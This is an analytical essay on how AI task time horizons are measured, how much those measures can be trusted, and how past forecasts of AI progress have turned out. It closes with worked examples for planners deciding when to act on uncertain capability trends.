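The agents improved more on the longer tasks, which lowered β and made the fitted curve flatter. The 50% horizon therefore grew quickly while the 80% horizon hardly changed. METR warns of this effect in its own fits, because a curve with two parameters can't fit short and long tasks separately. A model that gets better at hard tasks can even have a shorter 80% horizon as a result.

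This matters for Naam's argument that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. OpenAI's 80% horizon grows slowly in his figures, and his estimate of about 16 minutes agrees with the table. But 16 minutes is far below the two-to-eight-hour range in which these success rates were measured. The 50% horizon in the same data appears to double every five or six months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but still fast. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given better agents different work.

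Near-perfect reliability is even harder to measure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet led METR's chart with a horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI extrapolated the model's success curve and estimated a 99% horizon of less than a minute. Many jobs require that much reliability, but METR has too few tasks to check such figures. Human testers also failed about half of METR's hour-long tasks, sometimes only because they lacked expertise or got bored.

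### Whether an hour of task length keeps its meaning

Even a precise time horizon would be misleading if an hour of task length meant something different next year. The best models have moved into a range where METR had few tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range the best models moved through during much of 2025.

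Lee explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its upper limit. Lee therefore couldn't tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. In June 2026, METR obtained three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't consider the figures robust.

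The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by two statisticians at Berkeley, notes that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measured time. The problem is worse for long tasks. According to the statistician who replied to the reanalysis, people had completed only about five of the 30 longest. He recalled that for a group of METR tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

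Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. The Berkeley statisticians found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, so models crossed most of the two-to-30-minute range in that period. This may explain some of the speed-up METR measured, but it can't explain why the capability index, which doesn't use human times, also rose faster from 2024. Nobody knows whether there is another range between 16 hours and a month where difficulty hardly increases.

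A new version of the test suite can also change the apparent growth rate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR measured on both its first suite and Time Horizon 1.1. Models one doubling apart on the first suite were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, a four-month doubling time on the first suite becomes 3.3 months on the new one, and the yearly growth factor rises from 8 to 12. A forecaster who combined old and new values in one trend could mistake the change of suite for faster progress.

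Costa's audit covers 62 models up to August 2026. METR supplied 73% of the measurements and experimental results in it, so many apparently separate pieces of evidence share the same tasks and methods. Only seven models had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon, which makes it hard to test whether slower growth in compute would slow the horizon. Costa chose the models for a planned forecast and did not try to list every release, so these figures don't describe the whole field. The comparison of the two suites also uses very few models.

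### Work that the tests leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that last months involve other people. None of the tasks has a model work with a person over several exchanges, so it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean completing a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or doing it entirely alone. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. He concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

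Doing long software tasks is useful in itself, but a horizon in one field can be a poor guide to others. Epoch AI points out that a horizon based on chess would have put the computers of the early 1990s at hours or days. It also gives email as an example of short work that is hard to automate. A model can write a message in seconds, but it may not know what two people agreed in a meeting or whether the user wants the job on offer.

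Differences between tasks affect both the measured level of AI capability and its trend. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up since 2024 on work whose quality is harder to check. On OpenAI's internal tasks, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models. A single trend line for research would depend on how many tasks of each kind it included.

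### An 87-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a forum writer tried to estimate the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview before METR had measured it. The writer read scores off Anthropic's chart of its own capability index, about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. Anthropic had calculated that its index was rising 4.28 times as fast as before if the trend changed at Opus 4.6. The writer therefore counted the two months as 8.6 months of normal progress. At one doubling every three months, that made 2.86 doublings:

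12 hours × 2^2.86 = 87 hours

METR later measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes METR's caution that measurements at this level are noisy. The model had reached the limit of the test, so METR's result doesn't rule out a true horizon of 87 hours or more, but it doesn't support a figure that high either.

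Most of the excess came from the choice of where to place the change in trend. Anthropic had also calculated the speed-up with the change at the earlier Opus 4.5, which gave 1.86 instead of 4.28. With 1.86, the same method gives 28 hours. Applying the rule that five index points equal one doubling to the eight-point jump gives 36 hours. Both estimates fall inside METR's interval. The 4.28 figure was based on a few very recent models, so one exceptional release could raise it a lot.

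The starting point was also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and multiplying both ends by the same growth gives 38 to 480 hours for Mythos Preview. The writer warned that the figures were extremely uncertain and thought the jump was probably an outlier. The writer then calculated that if the horizon doubled every month, it would rise from 87 hours to about 11,000 by the end of 2026.

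### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Defenders of the time horizon reply that these errors mostly affect its level, while forecasts depend more on its slope. Kwa and colleagues found that an error shared by all the models hardly changes the slope. If a 16-hour horizon were really seven hours, three doublings in a year would give a forecast of 56 hours instead of 128, but the doubling time would still be four months. METR regards the long-run slope as the main result of its original study.

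*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It repeats METR's analysis but treats human completion times as uncertain instead of fixed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

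The reply is weaker when the error grows with task length. If METR's estimates for its longest tasks were twice as long as they should be, Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon would really be eight hours. The next table shows how this would change the doubling time, depending on which earlier model Mythos Preview is compared with.

| Earlier model | Doubling time at 16 hours | Doubling time at 8 hours |
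|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 5.8 months | 6.2 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.5 months | 4.7 months |

The long-run trend barely changes, but the recent yearly growth factor drops from about 11 to 6. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this possibility because most of the longer tasks lack measured human times. The error could also go the other way if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster. Long tasks would then look too short and recent growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened.

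The defenders are therefore right about the trend since 2019, but a forecaster can't choose among the three curves from that trend alone. The forecaster also has to know whether the slope has changed recently, and any estimate of the recent slope depends on the tasks with the least reliable human times.

Different measures also give different slopes. OpenAI's own version of the capability index shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's public index has gained about 14 a year since late 2024, and Anthropic calculated a gain of about 29 a year on its own version from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. These figures don't contradict one another, because they cover different tests, models and periods. But a slope that is robust within one measure may not hold on another.

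### Evidence that would separate the curves

The most direct improvement would be a set of tasks long enough that the best models still fail many of them. METR has started to provide this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's latest capability results. The update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

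Measuring how long people take to complete month-long tasks would be expensive. On METR's fitted curve, people would succeed at only about 3% of them. At that rate, METR would need about 33 attempts to get one success, or about 5,500 hours of skilled work if each attempt lasted the full month. Better pay and testers who know the subject should raise the success rate, but three successful attempts at one task would still take about 500 hours.

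Forecasters also need the same models measured on both old and new suites. Costa estimates that METR would need about 31 shared models, instead of seven, to detect a 10% change of scale reliably. Developers retire old models, so they have to be measured while they are still available. METR used a substitute for GPT-3 because it was no longer accessible. Keeping one suite unchanged for several years would avoid part of the problem, but the best models would eventually saturate it.

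METR's update also includes tasks that require judgement, which matter for predicting whether AI can speed up its own development. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Repeating these tests on late-2027 models would show whether judgement improves nearly as fast as coding.

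## How one-year forecasts have turned out

Several curves fit past measurements about equally well, so forecasters also look at which predictions have come true. Since 2021, researchers have collected dated forecasts of AI progress and compared them with the results. Most of these forecasts predicted too little progress, and extending the recent trend was usually more accurate than expecting it to fade. Some well-known predictions of much faster progress were wrong by about as much in the other direction.

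### Mathematics and exam questions, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests as of each June from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. In log-odds, they had predicted about a quarter of the actual gain. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

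Almost all of that gain came from one model, Minerva, which its developers published on the last day that counted. If they had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low. The accuracy of a one-year forecast for a single test can depend heavily on when one model is released.

Some forecasters did much better in the second year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, scored the predictions he and others had made in mid-2022 for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were slightly better than his. The Hypermind forecasters missed again on MMLU, with a mid-2022 median forecast of only 72.5%.

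Steinhardt had also listed the sources he expected the improvement on MATH to come from, which let him check his reasoning as well as his numbers. He had assumed that only some of them would contribute, but most did. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data.

Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did worse on these tests than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament, they initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Models passed that score a year early. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, so general forecasting skill may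 have made up for weaker knowledge of AI.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran a larger exercise for 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people took the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were an unusual group, as half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

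The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2025. The last column is the predicted gain divided by the actual gain, so 1 means a correct forecast and 0.5 means forecasters expected half as much progress as occurred. Gains are in log-odds, except for RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages.

| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Predicted gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
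| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.5 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The forecasters were nearly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, which means they expected twice the actual progress. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the starting scores in the table include o3's results. Anyone who answered before the announcement saw a starting score of 2% for FrontierMath instead of 24%.

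The forecasters' written explanations suggest why they missed. On Cybench, some didn't extend the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, many reasoned that tests usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb, and that developers were working hard on this benchmark. Epoch AI considers those arguments sound and has no firm explanation for why scores didn't rise further.

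Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 made more aggressive one-year forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A good one-year record is therefore weak evidence for someone's views about 2030 or 2040.

AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up researchers, and public opinion among its subjects. The answers cover all of 2026, so nobody can score them fully before January 2027.

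### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions in October.

Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both his forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

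Todd's FrontierMath forecast shows how much a prediction can depend on who makes it. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Todd made his forecast at least seven months later, with more recent results available, yet he predicted a lower score for a date one year after theirs.

Most of the panel expected models' time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached three hours in April. Todd had predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

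He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected low test scores forward in equal percentage-point steps instead of on a logarithmic scale. He had corrected both methods by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

Forecasts about mathematical research varied most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025, but none did. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one,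 the Navier–Stokes problem. Confirming the proof could take years, but if it is correct, McLau's date was about nine months too early and the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

### Back-testing the time horizon

A back-test shows what a forecaster would have predicted by extending METR's trend. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a 50% horizon of 121 minutes on METR's current task suite. In March 2026, about 340 days later, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". The forecast is

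121 minutes × 2^(340 / doubling time in days)

| Assumption | When METR published the rate | Forecast for March 2026 | Compared with 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 2 hours | 8 times too low |
| Doubling every 207 days | By April 2025 | 6 hours | 2.5 times too low |
| Doubling every 143 days | By April 2025, with low confidence | 10 hours | 1.5 times too low |
| Doubling every 131 days | January 2026 | 12 hours | 1.3 times too low |
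| Doubling every 89 days | January 2026 | 28 hours | 1.8 times too high |

The bottom two rows use rates that METR calculated in January 2026, partly from models released after o3, so they aren't forecasts anyone could have made in April 2025. By mid-2025 the best available estimate was a doubling every five months, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025). That rate gives between nine and ten hours.

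A forecaster who used only what was known in April 2025 would therefore have guessed too low, but would have been much closer than someone who expected no progress. METR's long-run trend had the most data behind it, but its forecast of six hours falls below the 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. The faster rates all give forecasts inside that interval, so this result can't show which of them was best.

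In January 2026, METR introduced its current task suite, on which o3 scores 121 minutes instead of the original 110. In March it corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. These changes are too small to affect the comparison between the long-run trend and the faster rates. The choice of starting model has a larger effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and extending the long-run trend from there gives less than four hours for March 2026.

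### Cotra's forecast and correction

Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025. She had overestimated progress on nearly every test. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

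Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December 2026, and she raised this to 24 because the trend might have sped up. Fifteen days later, METR published doubling times for more recent models. Over 13 months from Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 131 days gives about 39 hours, and one of 89 days gives about 104. Her 80th percentile was close to the 39 hours from the slower rate.

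By early March she considered the forecast much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In her correction in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she treated that estimate as too noisy to take literally and gave more weight to individual results. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours at least once, and it solved four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

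Cotra also saw a reason why very long tasks might be easier than they look. People can divide a month-long project among several workers, but they can rarely divide an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any length by dividing them up. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. A colleague suggested measuring tasks by how long a whole team would need, rather than one person.

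It is not yet clear whether either of her numbers is right. April's measurement of roughly 17 hours is closer to 24 hours than to 100, but it was at the limit of what METR's old tasks could measure, and the rough conversion from the capability index gives about 64 hours. Her January question was about the longest horizon METR would report, while her correction was about what models could actually do.

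Her forecast for the capability index has been easier to check. She predicted 169 for the end of 2026 by taking the top score of 154 and adding about a year of growth at 15.5 points a year. The index reached 174 in November, so progress was again faster than the recent trend, although Epoch AI had revised its scores since her forecast.

In the same January post, Cotra made ten forecasts about specific tasks. She gave five an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and five harder ones a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) contains her August assessment.

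| Field | Task with an 80% chance | By August | Task with a 20% chance | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly | Make a film of festival quality | No |
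| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game | Probably | Make an excellent, much more ambitious game | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that these milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may still have been right. If by December AI has made the short film but not organised the party, and the mathematics paper counts, then four of the five likely tasks and one of the five unlikely ones will have happened, as probabilities of 80% and 20% imply.

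The Brier score measures this kind of accuracy:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. In the case just described, Cotra would score 0.16, while someone who gave every task a 50% chance would score 0.25. Her grades also involve judgement, and she relied partly on AI models to assess the tasks. She acknowledges that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

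### Predictions of faster progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI systems might automate AI research and then become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Two of its co-authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In July 2026 they raised their preliminary estimate to 75%.

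At 65% of the predicted pace, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. If the horizon actually doubles three times in a year, a forecaster who overestimates the pace as much as in the 75% case expects four doublings, and so predicts a horizon twice as long as the actual one. A forecaster who expects a doubling every seven months makes a slightly larger error in the other direction, predicting a horizon that is too short by a factor of 2.4.

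The 65% depends on how the authors combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, and their averages ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median prediction is 84%. Results also varied by subject. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only from 72% to 74.5%. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the authors' original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path in their published graph, which contained an error.

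The scenario described the course of events its authors considered most likely, and they expected delays to be more likely than faster progress. Todd notes that its dates were therefore earlier than their median forecasts, and he still considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Naam is less impressed, because the scenario also overestimated progress on OpenAI's own research tasks.

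Company leaders have also overestimated progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code sometime between June and September 2025, and perhaps nearly all of it by March 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's own merged code at over 80% in May 2026, so even at Anthropic, progress was probably at least eight months behind his prediction. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false, though models' uneven abilities make it hard to assess. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and he advises expecting what they predict in six months to take six to 18 months.

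Anthropic's most ambitious prediction is still unresolved. In March 2025, it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt takes powerful AI to include systems that can automate nearly all AI research and most remote office work. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do these things by July 2027.

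Greenblatt also worked out which earlier events to expect if the prediction was right. He assumed fairly smooth progress towards powerful AI in March 2027 and compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to 60% of its original length. He also assumed that a model's horizon inside an AI company would be half its METR horizon, because real engineering tasks are harder than test problems. The last column below reverses this rule by doubling his in-company horizons, and it treats "many months" as three months.

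| Date | Engineering work that AI completes more than half the time | METR horizon required |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One-day tasks | 16 hours |
| June 2026 | Two-week tasks | 160 hours |
| September 2026 | Tasks of many months | About 1,000 hours |
| December 2026 | Nearly all research engineering | |

Mythos Preview met the March milestone on this measure, although OpenAI's agents succeeded that month on only 13% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks. Even the converted figure of about 64 hours for November is well short of the June milestone. Powerful AI by early 2027 would therefore need a much more sudden jump than Greenblatt assumed. He had given that outcome a probability of about 6% in late 2025.

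Greenblatt was right to doubt Anthropic's path, but his preferred trend was too slow. It implied time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Models reached both by April. Over this period, the recent trend was more accurate than the long-run trend or the companies' predictions.

### Revenue, jobs and public opinion

Respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 underestimated revenue, and this was one of their largest errors. The table gives forecasts of annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

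| Forecaster | Companies and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | $110 billion | Not yet known |
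| Todd | Frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet known |

Even *AI 2027* predicted too little revenue for 2026, though Todd's forecast may turn out too high. Some of the 2025 error came from an outdated starting figure. The organisers gave respondents $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even if respondents had tripled the correct figure, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

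Forecasters did better on broad economic effects. Todd, like most others, expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. In December 2025, Understanding AI gave a 90% chance that US output in the third quarter of 2026 would be no more than 3.5% higher than a year earlier. This forecast was sensible but not difficult, because growth had stayed below that rate for the previous decade except during the recovery from Covid-19. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted fast technical progress were right, which makes the lack of economic disruption more puzzling.

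Public concern rose less than the AI Digest respondents expected. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. They had not expected models to give non-experts much help with such weapons.

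Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have been too high for some outcomes, too low for others and about right for the rest. AI companies' revenue can grow fivefold in a year because it starts from a small base. Total economic output and public opinion depend on many things besides AI, so a forecaster who expects little change in them over a year or two will usually be right.

### How much the record proves

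A long list of underestimates looks like strong evidence that the next forecast will also be too low. But the questions overlap. A model that improves at reasoning tends to score higher on mathematics, programming and cybersecurity together, so one surprise can produce a dozen wrong forecasts. If n questions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

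independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is just under two.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that forecasts are too low 80% of the time, and a 50% chance that they are too low and too high equally often. Ten independent underestimates in a row would raise the first probability to 99%, but two would raise it only to 72%.

Most of the forecasts also come from one period. Many forecasters in 2024 and 2025 still gave weight to the slower trend from before 2024, and their forecasts were all too low when the faster trend continued. They have since raised their estimates. If progress slows in 2027, their forecasts could all be too high because they would again be giving weight to an earlier trend. Predicting that the trend would continue worked well in these years, but there was no lasting slowdown to test how forecasters would handle one.

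The choice of tests adds a bias toward fast gains. Researchers write new tests because current models fail them, so scores start low and have room to rise. Developers then work on the tests that receive the most attention. A forecaster who expects fast gains on a new, well-known test will often be right, but this is weaker evidence about everyday work that nobody has made into a test. In Steinhardt's contest, models fell short of the forecast on only one test, which measured whether they could still recognise images altered to fool them.

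Grades also depend on how confident the forecasters were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% came fully true. That would be an excellent result if the forecasters had given each prediction a 50% chance, but a poor one if they had been 90% confident. Grading by hit rate without probabilities also rewards easy predictions.

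A fair score therefore needs probabilities, or a full range for numerical forecasts, and a simple rule to compare them with. For a growing quantity, one measure is

skill = 1 − |ln(forecast / result)| / |ln(baseline / result)|

A forecast scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is no better than the baseline, and below 0 if it is worse. The AI Digest forecast of $16 billion in revenue scores 0.59 against a baseline of no growth from $6.4 billion, and −0.40 against a baseline of triple that figure. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, so triple that amount is a fairer baseline, and it gives a score of 0.16. Because the choice of baseline can make the same forecast look good or bad, organisers should choose it before they know the result.

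Forecasters also need to settle in advance how they will decide the result. Epoch AI changed its figure for the best OSWorld score of 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result came from a model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because of how it had framed a question that required predicting what other panellists think, which is different from predicting what will happen.

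Finally, someone other than the forecaster should choose which predictions to grade. Todd, Cotra, Steinhardt and *AI 2027* all graded their own forecasts. They reported their mistakes openly, but people whose forecasts failed badly have less reason to publish a review. A contest that registers every forecast in advance, groups related questions together and runs through both fast and slow years would avoid most of these problems, but it would take several more years to produce a result.

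## Deciding while the trend is in doubt

Past forecasts can help a planner judge how likely each view of the trend is to be right, but they can't yet show which one is. Many decisions don't require knowing this. A planner mainly needs to estimate the chance that a particular capability will arrive within the year, and people who disagree about the trend may still agree that this chance is high enough to act on.

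### Adding up the branches

Over the next year, progress could stop, slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate. The planner gives each of these branches a probability, estimates how likely the capability is to arrive in each, and adds up the results:

chance of arrival = sum over branches of (probability of the branch × chance of arrival in that branch)

Suppose a hospital group expects AI agents to be able to break into its older equipment once the best time horizon is eight times as long as today's, or three doublings away. The estimate has a typical error of 1.8 doublings, because nobody knows exactly how long today's horizon is or how long a horizon the attack requires. If the errors follow a bell curve, then in each branch

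chance of arrival = Φ( (expected doublings − doublings needed) / typical error )

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The expected doublings in the table come from the forecasts for each view, and the weights are one planner's opinion.

| Branch | Expected doublings | Chance of arrival | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |
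| Slowdown | 1.7 | 24% | 30% | 7 points |
| Continuation | 3 | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Acceleration | 5.8 | 94% | 20% | 19 points |

The total is about 46%. The chance isn't zero if progress stops, because existing models may already be capable of the attack. The first row describes progress actually stopping, rather than just being set to zero in the calculation, so the planner should also allow for whatever might have caused the stop.

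### When the disagreement matters

Suppose new equipment costs 1 unit and an attack on the old equipment would cost 10. Replacing the equipment is worthwhile if

chance of arrival > cost of preparing / loss avoided

which here means a chance above 10%. Someone who is 80% sure of a stop, and puts the other 20% on continuation, gets 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%, and should prepare. That person would have to be about 89% sure of a stop before waiting became the better choice. Someone who is 80% sure of continuation gets 41% and should also prepare.

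Their disagreement starts to matter when preparation costs more.

| Cost of preparing | Prepare if the chance exceeds | 80% sure of a stop (14%) | 80% sure of continuation (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Prepare | Prepare |
| 3 | 30% | Wait | Prepare |
| 6 | 60% | Wait | Wait |

The two people disagree about what to do only when the required chance lies between 14% and 41%, so it makes sense to work out the costs before arguing about the trend. The required chance also depends on how much of the loss the preparation would prevent. If new equipment would prevent only 60% of it, the required chance rises from 10% to 17%, and the person who expects the trend to stop should wait.

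The answer also depends on who bears the loss. A developer that pays the full cost of a safeguard but would suffer only a fifth of the harm compares a cost of 1 with a loss of 2, so it waits until the chance reaches 50%. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that companies shouldn't set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities alone, because the risks fall on everyone.

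### Lead times

Suppose the hospital group needs nine months to replace its equipment. If it waits until someone demonstrates the attack, it will be exposed for nine months, while the time horizon grows almost fivefold at a four-month doubling time. To be ready in time, it has to start when the horizon reaches

starting horizon = dangerous horizon / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

If today's horizon is about 64 hours, the dangerous level is 512.

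| Doubling time | Growth during nine months | Start when the horizon reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 2.4 times | 210 hours |
| Four months | 4.8 times | 108 hours |
| Three months | 8 times | 64 hours |

Delays in measurement lengthen the lead time. If the public learns a model's horizon three months after the model comes into use, the lead time grows from nine months to 12. At a four-month doubling time, the group would then have to start now. Work on a safeguard that takes this long has to begin based on a forecast, because a measurement would confirm the danger too late.

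AI companies have sometimes acted this way. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that in July 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for models with high biological risk to ChatGPT Agent without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That November, OpenAI predicted in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that its models would reach its High risk level for cybersecurity "in the near future". According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the company arranged for METR to investigate its research because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

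### Medians, percentiles and triggers

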